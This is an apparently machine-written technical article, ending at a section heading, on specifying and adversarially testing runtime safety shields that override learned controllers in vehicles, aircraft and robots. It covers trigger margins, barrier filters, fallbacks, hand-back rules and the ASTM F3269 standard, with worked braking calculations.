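# Verifying Runtime Safety Shields for Learned Controllers by Adversarial Scenario Testing

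## What a runtime safety shield is and what its tests must show

A runtime safety shield checks a controller's commands while a machine is running and overrides those that would lead to harm. Engineers fit shields to drones, road vehicles, robot arms and aircraft, often because the controller is learned. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. It reads sensors and outputs commands, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, many times a second. It may drive or fly better than anything an engineer could write by hand, but nobody has proved that it will always do so safely.

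Such a proof is hard to get. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the reasons. Networks encounter real-world inputs unlike their training data, tiny malicious changes to an image can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the graphics processors that run them take highly variable amounts of time to produce answers. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every allowed input, works on some networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites safety proofs for a trained emergency-braking controller. It also reports that the method has severe problems with large models, partly because of their size and partly because nobody can write down exactly what an open-ended network should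 do.

If a small shield can stop every dangerous command, whatever the controller proposes, the safety argument only has to cover the shield. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that this argument gets no harder as the controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. But they do not think a shield excuses a bad controller, and they advise against using a shield where a simple controller would do the job, because it adds cost and parts that can fail.

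### One control cycle

Suppose a small robot vehicle is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. Its computer runs one control cycle every tenth of a second, during which the vehicle travels a metre.

At the start of a cycle, the sensors measure the vehicle's distance from the wall as 10.5 metres. The learned controller reads this and proposes holding speed. The command goes to the shield before it can reach the motors. The shield's monitor reads the vehicle's state and the proposed command, then applies the trigger condition, an exact test for whether to intervene. Here, the shield intervenes if the vehicle could no longer stop in time after one more cycle at the proposed speed. The vehicle would then be 9.5 metres from the wall and need 10 metres to stop, so the shield sends its fallback,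 full braking, to the actuators (the brakes and motors) instead. The vehicle stops half a metre short of the wall. At 12 metres, the shield would have passed on the same command unchanged.

A vehicle 9.5 metres from the wall at that speed can no longer avoid hitting it. The vehicle has left the recoverable set, the states from which some allowed control keeps the system safe from then on. At 10.5 metres it is in a boundary state, where it is still recoverable but one wrong command would take it out of the recoverable set. Testers mostly want to know how a shield behaves in boundary states.

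The controller can also be a human pilot, as in Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, which otherwise has the same parts. Hobbs and colleagues recount a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and the instructor shouted over the radio, but neither had any effect. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Correct warnings can fail in this way, which is why *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition as well as an alarm.

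### Switching, filtering and latched shields

The braking shield above is a switching shield, which replaces the controller's command with the fallback's. A filtering shield changes the command only as much as needed to satisfy its safety constraint. At 10.5 metres it would brake at about half strength, just enough to preserve the ability to stop, and from the next cycle on it would need almost full braking. Designers usually make the filter start correcting at a greater distance so that the ride is smoother.

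Hobbs and colleagues describe a good use for a filter in the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users submit code over the internet to control a swarm of small robots. The operators cannot check all the code in advance, and they want each experiment to stay close to the submitted code. A filter prevents collisions and otherwise does not interfere. However, it must solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and the designer still needs a backup in case the computer finds no solution. A switching shield is simpler but rougher, and it can chatter, flipping rapidly between the two controllers.

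Latching determines when the learned controller regains control. An unlatched shield returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, while a latched shield keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Tests must also cover the return of control. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is sound, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that the literature on safety algorithms tends to neglect failures in the handover between redundant systems.

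*Towards Safe World Models* reserves "shield" for a device that rejects or replaces commands, "safety filter" for one that adjusts them, and "runtime assurance" for one that switches to a trusted backup. Other writers use the terms interchangeably. Using "shield" for all three is convenient for testing, because each has a trigger that can misfire and a response that can fail.

### Where the idea came from

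The switching shield began as a way to try out new software. In the early 1990s, factories and armed forces were running outdated control programs because a faulty upgrade could halt a plant or worse. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because of what Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) called the upgrade paradox in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, while upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new program has a bug. The paper's Simplex architecture let the new program run the equipment while a trusted safety controller stood ready to take over.

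They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the bugs could not degrade the control. This was already an informal adversarial test of a shield. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. *SOTER* (2018) described a programming framework for safe robots and tested it on surveillance drones. By then, neural networks had become an obvious candidate for the untrusted component.

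The term "shield" came from a different group, computer scientists who generate programs automatically from logical specifications. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Learning to drive this way is dangerous, so the shield has to work during training as well as afterwards. The paper's method computes the shield in advance from a formal safety requirement and a coarse model of the surroundings. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. In the paper's example, a car approaching a cliff has to slow down long before anything detectable has gone wrong.

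### Why a proved shield still needs tests

Suppose an engineer proves that the braking shield never lets the vehicle reach the wall, assuming that the vehicle slows at exactly 5 metres per second squared, measures its position without error and brakes the instant the command goes out. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid where the real system departs significantly from it. A physical failure in service may also change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex*. The engineer can allow for some of these differences by proving safety for every disturbance up to a stated size, but must then measure whether real disturbances stay within that limit.

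The code can also differ from the proof. In the June 2022 version of the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, one sample trigger condition mistakenly hands control to the fallback when the safety margin is at least a small positive number. The surrounding text makes clear that the reverse was intended, and the reasoning about the intended condition holds. But a programmer who copied the formula as printed would get a shield that intervenes everywhere except close to danger, an error that a single test run would expose.

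Sensors and timing raise the same problem. Zheng and colleagues imagine a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. Everything computed from that description may be formally correct and still be wrong about the street. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural controller and its safety monitor in separate compartments of one chip. They stress that designers must determine the total delay between the two precisely, because it can destabilize the system.

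A proof covers every state in the model, but it relies on assumptions it cannot check. Tests can replace those assumptions with the real code, sensors, brakes and delays, though each test covers only one path through the states. A simulator built on the proof's model keeps the same assumptions, so a test in it checks little besides the code. Tests can also supply numbers the model lacks, such as how much margin a trigger needs. Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold found by testing is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

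### Why ordinary operation is a poor test

Watching a machine in normal operation reveals little about whether its shield works, because a shield on a decent controller rarely acts. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports simulated navigation tasks in which the shielded robots committed no safety violations and the shield made few overrides. According to the paper, this was likely because the trained controller spent nearly all its time in states already certified as safe. The result reflects well on the controller but is weak evidence about the shield, since a log with no overrides looks the same whether the shield is working or disabled.

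How often a shield overrides a controller depends on the controller's behavior as well as on the shield. The same paper found that an indoor task with a smaller certified region could need fewer overrides than an outdoor one. Few overrides with one version of a controller therefore don't imply few with the next, although a shield's main appeal is that it should work with any version.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports 200 runs of a shielded system in each of several obstacle layouts, with between 241 and 1,354 interventions per layout. The system succeeded in 97% of runs in one layout and 99% in another, so about six runs and two runs were unsuccessful. These results need some caution because the paper is promoting a rival method and an unsuccessful run may not be the shield's fault. Still, a tester can learn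 more from those few runs than from weeks of uneventful driving, and adversarial testing tries to produce such runs deliberately. It uses scenarios, which are test cases that fix the starting state, the surroundings, the controller's behaviour and any faults. Testers often replace the learned controller with a scripted one that deliberately issues dangerous commands.

### Four ways a shield can be wrong

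The most obvious error is failing to intervene. The monitor misses the danger, and the vehicle hits the wall at its full 10 metres per second. To catch this reliably, a test needs a measurement of the true state that is independent of the shield's sensors, because a monitor that misreads the distance will also log the run as safe. The test should also count a miss when the vehicle leaves the recoverable set but avoids a crash because the obstacle happened to move.

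In a late intervention, the shield acts too late for the fallback to work. If braking begins one cycle late, at 9.5 metres, the vehicle reaches the wall at about 2.2 metres per second. The test must record when the vehicle reached the trigger point, when the monitor responded and when the brakes took effect, because delay can occur at any stage. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses the problem at the design stage by computing shields that stay safe under a worst-case delay in their observations.

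A needless intervention is an override in a situation that would have stayed safe without it, such as full braking 30 metres from the wall when the controller was about to slow down anyway. A recording of the run can't show that an override was needless, because the override changed what happened next. In simulation the tester can rerun the scenario with the shield off, but on hardware someone has to predict what would have happened. Needless interventions can reduce safety by leading users to switch the shield off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this with Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's developers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions.

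The last error is an inadequate fallback, in which the shield acts when it should but its response fails or causes new damage. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They also describe a design in which an aircraft might leave its permitted airspace while avoiding terrain. A test must therefore continue after the override until the system reaches a state in which it can safely remain, and must check every safety requirement along the way, including those unrelated to the trigger.

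This error can look like a late intervention. If the vehicle's brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the shield triggers at 10.5 metres as specified, but the vehicle still hits the wall at 4 metres per second. Either an earlier trigger or better brakes would have prevented the crash. Unless the test records the actual deceleration, the tester cannot tell that it was lower than the value used to set the trigger distance.

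## Specifying when the shield acts, what it does and when it hands back control

A tester needs a written rule to judge whether the shield overrode the learned controller too late or unnecessarily. The rule must specify which states and commands make the shield act, what it then does, and when it returns control to the learned controller. If the rule is vague, two engineers can disagree about whether the shield acted correctly in the same run.

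### Limits on the state and the recoverable set

Safety requirements usually start as limits on the state of the system. Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a function φ(x) of the state x that must never fall below zero, and they call the states that satisfy every limit the constraint set. The braking vehicle's state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and its only limit is d ≥ 0. A vehicle half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second is still in the constraint set. An aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from its formation leader is also in its constraint set at 31 metres, even if it is closing too fast to turn aside.

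A shield must act before the system breaks a safety limit, while it is still in the recoverable set, where some allowed control can keep it safe from then on. For a vehicle that can brake at b metres per second squared, this set is every state with d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the distance available for stopping and v is the speed. With b = 5, the vehicle needs 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second, 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20 metres per second.

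The safe set should include only states from which some command leads to a next state that is also recoverable. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the next state be within the limits. A vehicle 9.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second meets that definition, because a tenth of a second later it is still about 8.5 metres away, but it can no longer stop in time. A tester who used this definition would pass a shield that let the vehicle run on almost to the wall.

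The set also depends on the fallback. If the obstacle were a pallet instead of a wall, a vehicle 9.5 metres away might still be able to steer around it, but not under a shield that can only brake. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the recoverable region by what the fallback controller can achieve. The specification should define the fallback before the trigger, because the trigger depends on it.

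Designers rarely know the region exactly. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that approximation errors in the proof add up, so the proved region is too small and the shield switches when it doesn't need to. After such a switch, their shield tries to prove, during operation, that the fallback would also have been safe from the state that triggered it. If the proof succeeds, the shield adds that state to the region and no longer intervenes there. This should reduce needless interventions, but it also changes the trigger during operation, so a test result holds only for the version of the region that the shield was using at the time.

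### A threshold on a computed margin

The simplest trigger is a threshold on a margin m(x) that the designer defines, such as spare distance. The shield acts when m(x) ≤ m₀, where m₀ is zero or a small buffer.

The earlier braking calculation assumed that the brakes act immediately and that the controller, at worst, keeps the vehicle at a constant speed. A usable trigger must allow for a delay before braking and for the worst command the controller could issue during that delay. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at v = 10 m/s and can accelerate at a = 2 m/s² during a delay of t = 0.2 s, then brakes at b = 5 m/s².

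- During the delay it covers vt + at²/2 = 2.00 + 0.04 = 2.04 metres.
- Its speed meanwhile rises to v + at = 10.4 m/s.
- Braking from that speed takes (v + at)²/(2b) = 108.16/10 = 10.82 metres.

The trigger distance is the sum of the two distances:

D(v) = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) = 12.86 metres.

The margin is m = d − D(v), and the shield acts when m ≤ 0. Because D depends on speed, the monitor has to recalculate it in every cycle. At 5 m/s, D is only 3.96 metres.

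A designer who allowed for the delay but not the acceleration would calculate 12 metres. If the controller then accelerated during the delay, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 2.9 m/s. Of the missing 0.86 metres, 4 centimetres is extra distance covered during the delay, and the rest is extra distance needed to brake from a higher speed.

The specification must also state when the delay starts. The monitor checks the state every 0.1 s, so the vehicle can be at 12.87 metres in one check, just outside the trigger distance, and at 11.86 metres in the next. The 0.2 s delay must therefore be measured from the last check that let a command through, which leaves 0.1 s to compute the override and apply the brakes. If an engineer measured 0.2 s from the check that fires the trigger, the true delay could reach 0.3 s and the correct trigger distance would be 14.33 metres. Any error in the assumed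 braking would also change the correct trigger distance.

A margin can also be a time. For Auto GCAS on the F-16, engineers measured how many seconds remained before a pull-up would only just scrape the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that the engineers based the upper limit on a 1995 study in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The engineers settled on 1.5 seconds and counted any later activation as free of nuisance. The system therefore had to activate within those last 1.5 seconds, while a pull-up could still clear the ground.

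### A barrier constraint in a filtering shield

A filtering shield needs a rule that restricts commands gradually. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero on the boundary of the recoverable set and positive inside it, then limits how fast h may fall. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues give, for a system that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the shield sends the allowed command u that solves

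minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖²
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command changes it, so the term with ∇h is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α increases with h, and α(0) = 0. Far inside the recoverable set, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly and nearly every command satisfies the constraint. On the boundary, α(h) is zero, and the constraint rules out any command that would reduce h. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, and good solvers find a solution whenever one exists.

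For the braking vehicle, a suitable function is h = 2bd − v². Distance falls at the rate v and speed changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −2bv − 2vu. With α(h) = kh, the constraint becomes

u ≤ −b + k(2bd − v²)/(2v).

The constant k determines how early the filter starts to correct. The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that the filter allows at 10 m/s for a vehicle whose engine can deliver at most 2 m/s².

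| Distance from wall | k = 1 per second | k = 4 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m | no restriction | no restriction |
| 20 m | 0 | no restriction |
| 15 m | −2.5 | no restriction |
| 12.5 m | −3.75 | 0 |
| 11 m | −4.5 | −3 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 |

With k = 1, the filter stops the vehicle from accelerating at 20 metres, while with k = 4 it does nothing at that distance and brakes much more abruptly later. Both behaviours are acceptable, so a tester who doesn't know k cannot tell a correct intervention at 18 metres from a faulty one. Both columns also ignore the delay. To include it, the designer can evaluate h at the state predicted for when the command takes effect.

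The choice of h matters too. With h = d, the acceleration would drop out of the constraint, because it has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example and point to extended methods for such cases. In every state of the set, some allowed command must also satisfy the constraint. Full braking always does so here, since the limit never falls below −b while h ≥ 0. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that in more complicated systems, limited actuators and conflicting constraints can leave the filter without a solution. Testers can search for states in which a filter comes close to having no solution.

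### Simulating the fallback before each command

For many machines nobody can write down h. The shield can instead check, in every cycle, whether its fallback would still work after the next command. The procedure that Hobbs and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Predict the state x′ that the proposed command would produce one cycle later.
2. Simulate the fallback from x′ for N steps, which gives the states x′₀ to x′_N.
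3. Pass the proposed command if x′₀ to x′_(N−1) all lie in the constraint set and x′_N lies in a backup set. Otherwise, use the fallback.

The backup set is a set of states, usually small, in which the system can safely remain indefinitely. For the vehicle, these are the states in which it has stopped short of the wall. Without the backup set, the shield's check could miss a coming crash. If the vehicle is 9.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, a one-second simulation of full braking ends 2 metres from the wall with no limit broken, but the vehicle is still moving at 5 m/s and will hit the wall.

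With this check, the fallback does not need a proof. If the routine that plans the fallback fails to find a safe plan in a given cycle, the shield can still follow the last plan that passed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a neural network could then propose the plans. The safety argument depends on the simulation rather than on a proof of the fallback, so the simulator's model is part of the trigger and the specification has to identify it.

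The simulation computes only separate moments, so it can miss a limit broken between two of them. Designers can compensate by shortening the time step or tightening the limits. Predictions also become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A reachability check deals with uncertainty by simulating a whole set of states, such as every position consistent with the sensor's error, and it triggers if any of them could break a limit. This makes the shield more cautious and takes more computing time. As Jäger and colleagues explain, the simple shapes used to enclose the possible states tend to grow with each step, until the shield triggers over futures that could not happen.

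Their alternative is to do the heavy computation in advance. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path on a pavement. Before the robot sets out, a program divides the possible deviations in position and heading into small cells and stores the cells from which the fallback provably recovers. During the drive, the shield only looks up whether the predicted state lies in a stored cell. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The stored cells differ with the curvature of the path, because the fallback can recover from some deviations on a bend in one direction but not the other. A scenario for this shield therefore has to specify the bend ahead as well as the robot's position to determine whether the shield should act.

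### Limits on the probability of harm

Sometimes the surroundings behave randomly, and no command is certain to be safe. A pedestrian at the kerb might step out or might not. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a in state s a risk, the probability that the system will break the safety requirement if it takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

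risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and p_min is the lowest violation probability that any behaviour can achieve from there. With an absolute threshold λ, the shield allows an action if risk(s, a) ≤ λ.

But in some states every action exceeds the threshold. Suppose a pedestrian has just stumbled into the road, and the risk is 4% for braking, 7% for swerving and 30% for driving on. A 1% threshold would block all three, but the vehicle has to do something. Pranger and Könighofer call such states dangerous and make an exception for them. The shield then allows only the actions with the lowest risk, which in this case means braking.

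Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the problem by comparing each action with the best one available. Their shield allows an action if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. The safest action always passes, so the shield can never block everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, which allows braking and swerving but not driving on.

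A relative threshold has its own drawback, because it is strictest when there is little danger and loosest when there is a lot. If one action is entirely safe, the rule blocks every action with any risk, even one in a million. If the best action carries a 60% risk, the same δ = 0.5 allows every action, including one that is certain to cause a crash. Jansen and colleagues let the user change δ during operation, and in critical situations δ = 1 leaves only the safest actions. That helps, but the specification must then define which situations are critical, which brings back something like an absolute limit. For a machine that can hurt people, an absolute limit with a stated exception seems easier to test.

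The two papers also use δ in opposite senses. For Jansen and colleagues, a higher δ makes the shield stricter, while for Pranger and Könighofer it makes the shield more permissive. A specification that gives only "δ = 0.9" could therefore describe a very cautious shield or a nearly useless one.

Neither threshold limits the risk of a whole journey. Both calculations assume the safest possible behaviour after the current action, but the learned controller may keep taking barely acceptable risks. If each of 100 decisions carried an independent 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%. A shield can also miss dangers beyond its forecast horizon. Jansen and colleagues calculated risk over ten steps in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player must avoid roaming ghosts. Against one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. Against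 three, the shielded player won only 7% of games, and against four it won none, because ghosts could encircle the player in ways that a shield with a ten-step forecast did not prevent.

### What the fallback does and what it relies on

Stopping is the natural fallback for a ground robot, since a robot at rest in a safe place can stay there. It requires working brakes and a place where nothing will hit the robot, and these aren't always available. A car that stops in a motorway lane may avoid one danger but risks being hit by other traffic, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

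Such an aircraft can circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft can drift in an orbit that stays at least a set distance from its neighbour. Hobbs and colleagues give both as examples of holding patterns that can serve as backup sets. Holding needs room and, for an aircraft, fuel. The pattern must also tolerate some disturbance, since a slight push can move a system off an exact orbit. The fallback should therefore start the system in the pattern and steer it back if it is pushed off.

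Slowing down keeps the machine useful and makes a later stop easier. Evasion, such as the roll and pull-up of Auto GCAS, needs a clear path and a monitor that can locate that path. Some shields choose among several manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues report that the midair collision avoidance system Auto ACAS considers nine. They also describe a popular rule for such designs, which is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it. This minimises needless interventions but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

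Some fallbacks are designed to allow damage. *ASTM F3269*, an account of an aviation standard by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft it, describes a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over empty country. If the aircraft crosses the boundary of its permitted area, the shield ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. The aircraft may be lost even though the shield has worked as specified, so a tester who had not read the specification might well record a failure.

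The specification must also list the situations in which the shield must not act. The conceptual requirements for Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce forbid an automatic recovery during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack and after the failure of a supporting subsystem. Each exclusion needs its own scenario, in which the trigger condition holds and the shield should do nothing. Where several shields share a machine, the specification must set their order of priority. One research design for unmanned aircraft imitates a human pilot and deals with the most critical violation first.

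Finally, the shield may find no admissible command. One possibility is that a safe command exists but the solver didn't find it in time. The shield can then use a backup it has already checked. Jäger and colleagues handle a related case by recording, in each cycle, which of several fallback controllers last passed the check, and switching to that one when none passes for the new command. The other possibility is that the system has already left the recoverable set, perhaps because a pedestrian appeared from behind a van. No command is safe then, but some do less harm than others, and full braking at least lowers the impact speed. A specification that only requires the shield to "maintain safety" doesn't cover this case.

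### The Collins Aerospace taxiing shield

A shield may need responses other than an emergency stop, as a taxiing aircraft shows. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, built a demonstration in which a neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images to guide the steering. The shield described in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) is meant to keep the aircraft on the pavement and minimise unnecessary stops on the runway. These aims conflict, because a shield that stopped the aircraft at the first sign of a possible problem would keep it on the pavement but block the runway.

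The shield therefore has three commands. Under NORMAL, the network guides the aircraft at its usual speed. SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. The shield checks the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, at the current position and predicts it for the point where the aircraft would come to rest. Either value can trigger SLOW or HALT.

Cofer's reasons for the middle step are that it shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to improve its estimate, and gives the monitors time to become more certain of theirs. In the braking example, halving the speed from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the trigger distance by more than two thirds, from 12.86 metres to 3.96. The extra time may also allow a doubt to clear up before it makes a stop necessary.

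The monitors do not use the neural network. The preferred one calculates the cross-track error from satellite navigation. If that is missing or less accurate, the shield uses a conventional vision program that detects the painted line. If both are unavailable, it uses inertial sensors, starting from the last good estimate and adding up the measured accelerations. Errors in this sum grow with time, so a fixed threshold that is adequate just after the switch to inertial sensing may be too loose a minute later. Collins used formal specifications to generate the logic that selects the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the logic is correct. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the estimates.

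Because the shield has three commands, a tester must check which one it issued as well as whether it acted. Issuing SLOW when the rule calls for HALT is an error, and so is issuing HALT when SLOW would be enough. The tests used deliberately badly trained networks. Cofer does not publish the numerical limits for the three commands, which an outsider repeating the tests would need to judge any single run.

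### Handing back control

The system switches rapidly between the controller and the fallback when the fallback improves the situation slightly, which clears the trigger condition. The controller then takes over again and makes the same proposal as before, which fires the trigger again.

Suppose the shield in the braking example is unlatched, so that it releases the vehicle as soon as the margin is positive. The controller always proposes full acceleration and, in this case, every command takes effect immediately. By the formula for D(v), one 0.1 s cycle of full braking raises the margin by 0.14 metres at any speed, while one cycle of acceleration at 9.5 m/s lowers it by 1.40 metres. The shield therefore brakes for one cycle, releases the vehicle for one, then has to brake for nine or ten to recover the margin. At 5 m/s, a cycle of acceleration lowers the margin by only 0.77 metres, so the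 shield releases the vehicle again after five or six cycles of braking. The vehicle lurches towards the wall, more often as it slows. It doesn't crash, because the trigger works every time, but the lurching is bad for the brakes, the cargo and any passengers.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means making the return threshold stricter than the trigger. Suppose the shield triggers at a margin of zero and returns control only at 1.4 metres. It now brakes for a full second, to 5 m/s, before releasing the vehicle. The controller accelerates again, and after two cycles the shield triggers a second time and brakes the vehicle to a standstill 1.4 metres from the wall. The margin there is 1.34 metres, just below the return threshold, and it does not grow while the vehicle is stationary. The alternation has ended, but the shield will never release the vehicle. The designer may have intended this,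 or it may strand a robot in a corridor, so the specification has to state whether the permanent stop is intended and who or what may release the vehicle.

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in control for at least a set period and so limits how often the two controllers can alternate. The timer must delay only the hand-back. If it also prevented the shield from acting again soon after a release, it would leave a period without protection. A long dwell does not suit every fallback. Auto GCAS, for example, releases the aircraft as soon as its path is clear, and the pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre.

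Jäger and colleagues consider fixed dwell times needlessly conservative and base the hand-back on the robot's state instead. They calculate a number V(x) that grows as the robot's position and heading deviate from the path, and a limit c below which the fallback provably brings the robot back. The shield returns control when V(x) ≤ αc, where α is a hysteresis ratio between 0 and 1, not the function α in the barrier constraint. This ensures that the robot is well inside the region where the proof holds when the learned controller takes over. The learned controller could still drive it out, so the shield has to check the first command after the hand-back like any other.

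All these rules depend only on the machine's state, not on the reason for the override. If low sun misled a camera network, it could still mislead the network after the machine brakes. The Collins shield has a separate monitor that estimates whether the network's current input resembles its training data. Cofer uses this monitor to decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, so a good aircraft state would not be enough if the image were still unfamiliar.

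The fault may also lie in how the controller was trained. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, most of them with various kinds of shield, and concluded that training with a shield always carries some risk that the controller will come to depend on it. Handing control back to such a controller is likely to lead to another override. It makes sense to limit the number of overrides per trip and keep the fallback in charge once the controller exceeds the limit.

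### The standard ASTM F3269-21

Aviation has a common vocabulary for much of this. The standards body ASTM International published the second edition of its standard on shields for unmanned aircraft in 2021, under the designation F3269-21. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has certified, which can be a learned controller or simply commercial software with no development records. Around it stand four components:

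- The input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency before the other components use it.
- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and chooses which source should have control.
- The switch passes on the output of that source and no other.
- The recovery function, of which there may be several, produces output intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

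All four must be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that the developers worked with the required rigour. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the required level of rigour is the one the complex function itself would have needed. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the shield has to meet the strictest level. The safety monitor commands the switch to a recovery function and hands control back to the complex function.

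The most useful part for testers is the distinction between two limits. The predefined bounds are the acceptable limits for the whole system, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the shield, whatever the complex function did. The safety monitor trigger threshold is derived from these bounds and determines when the monitor switches. Designers fix both in advance, though either can be a formula instead of a constant. For the braking vehicle, the threshold is D(v) and the bound is the wall, so the shield should act when the vehicle passes D(v) and has failed if the vehicle touches the wall.

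The gap between the two limits has to cover every delay. The standard's first edition, from 2017, divided the time into an input delay for sensing and checking, a decision delay for the monitor and switch, a delay before the recovery function starts, and the time the aircraft takes to respond. It also suggested that repeated recoveries in one mission may indicate that the complex function is not working properly, which supports a limit on overrides.

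Nagarajan and colleagues also require coverage, meaning that at every point where the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation there. If the braking vehicle's distance sensor has a range of 25 metres, it covers the trigger distance at 14 m/s, which is 23.58 metres. At 15 m/s the trigger distance is 26.76 metres, so the sensor detects the wall too late to guarantee a stop. The vehicle must therefore not travel at 15 m/s, however good its controller is.

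The standard leaves the numbers to the designer. Its drafters mention stable switching and chatter as problems engineers must solve, but treat implementation details as outside its scope. A designer who follows the standard will give the shield the right parts and ask the right questions, but still has to write a specification that a tester can use.

### What a testable specification must contain

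- **Safety limits**, each as a measurable quantity, with the value at which a violation begins.
- **Operating range**, including speeds, surroundings, sensor ranges and the states in which no guarantee applies.
- **Measured inputs**, with the largest error allowed in each and the rule for choosing between sensors that disagree.
- **Trigger condition**, as a formula with the value of every constant, the direction of every inequality, and the horizon of any forecast or probability.
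- **Total delay**, with the events at which it starts and ends and the worst command the controller can issue during it.
- **Exclusions**, meaning the situations in which the shield must stay inactive although the trigger condition holds.
- **Fallback**, with its exact commands, the performance it relies on and the safe state in which it should end.
- **Priority** among several fallbacks, or several shields on the same machine.
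- **Response when no command is admissible**, with separate rules for a solver that runs out of time and for a system that is already beyond recovery.
- **Hand-back**, with the return threshold, the minimum dwell time, any check on the controller itself, the number of overrides allowed and the person or program that may release a latched shield.
- **Versions** of the model, the stored recoverable set and the software to which all these values apply.

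## Scripting scenarios that bring the system to the trigger

A specification defines the correct response to a given state and command, but the tester must still choose which situations to test. Even the braking vehicle allows many combinations of speed, distance, command and fault, and most of them don't require the shield to intervene. A hazard analysis narrows the choice by working backwards from the losses people want to prevent to the events that could defeat the shield. The tester then needs to find the states where those events do the most damage, which are usually close to the trigger.

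### The Have Leash hazard analysis

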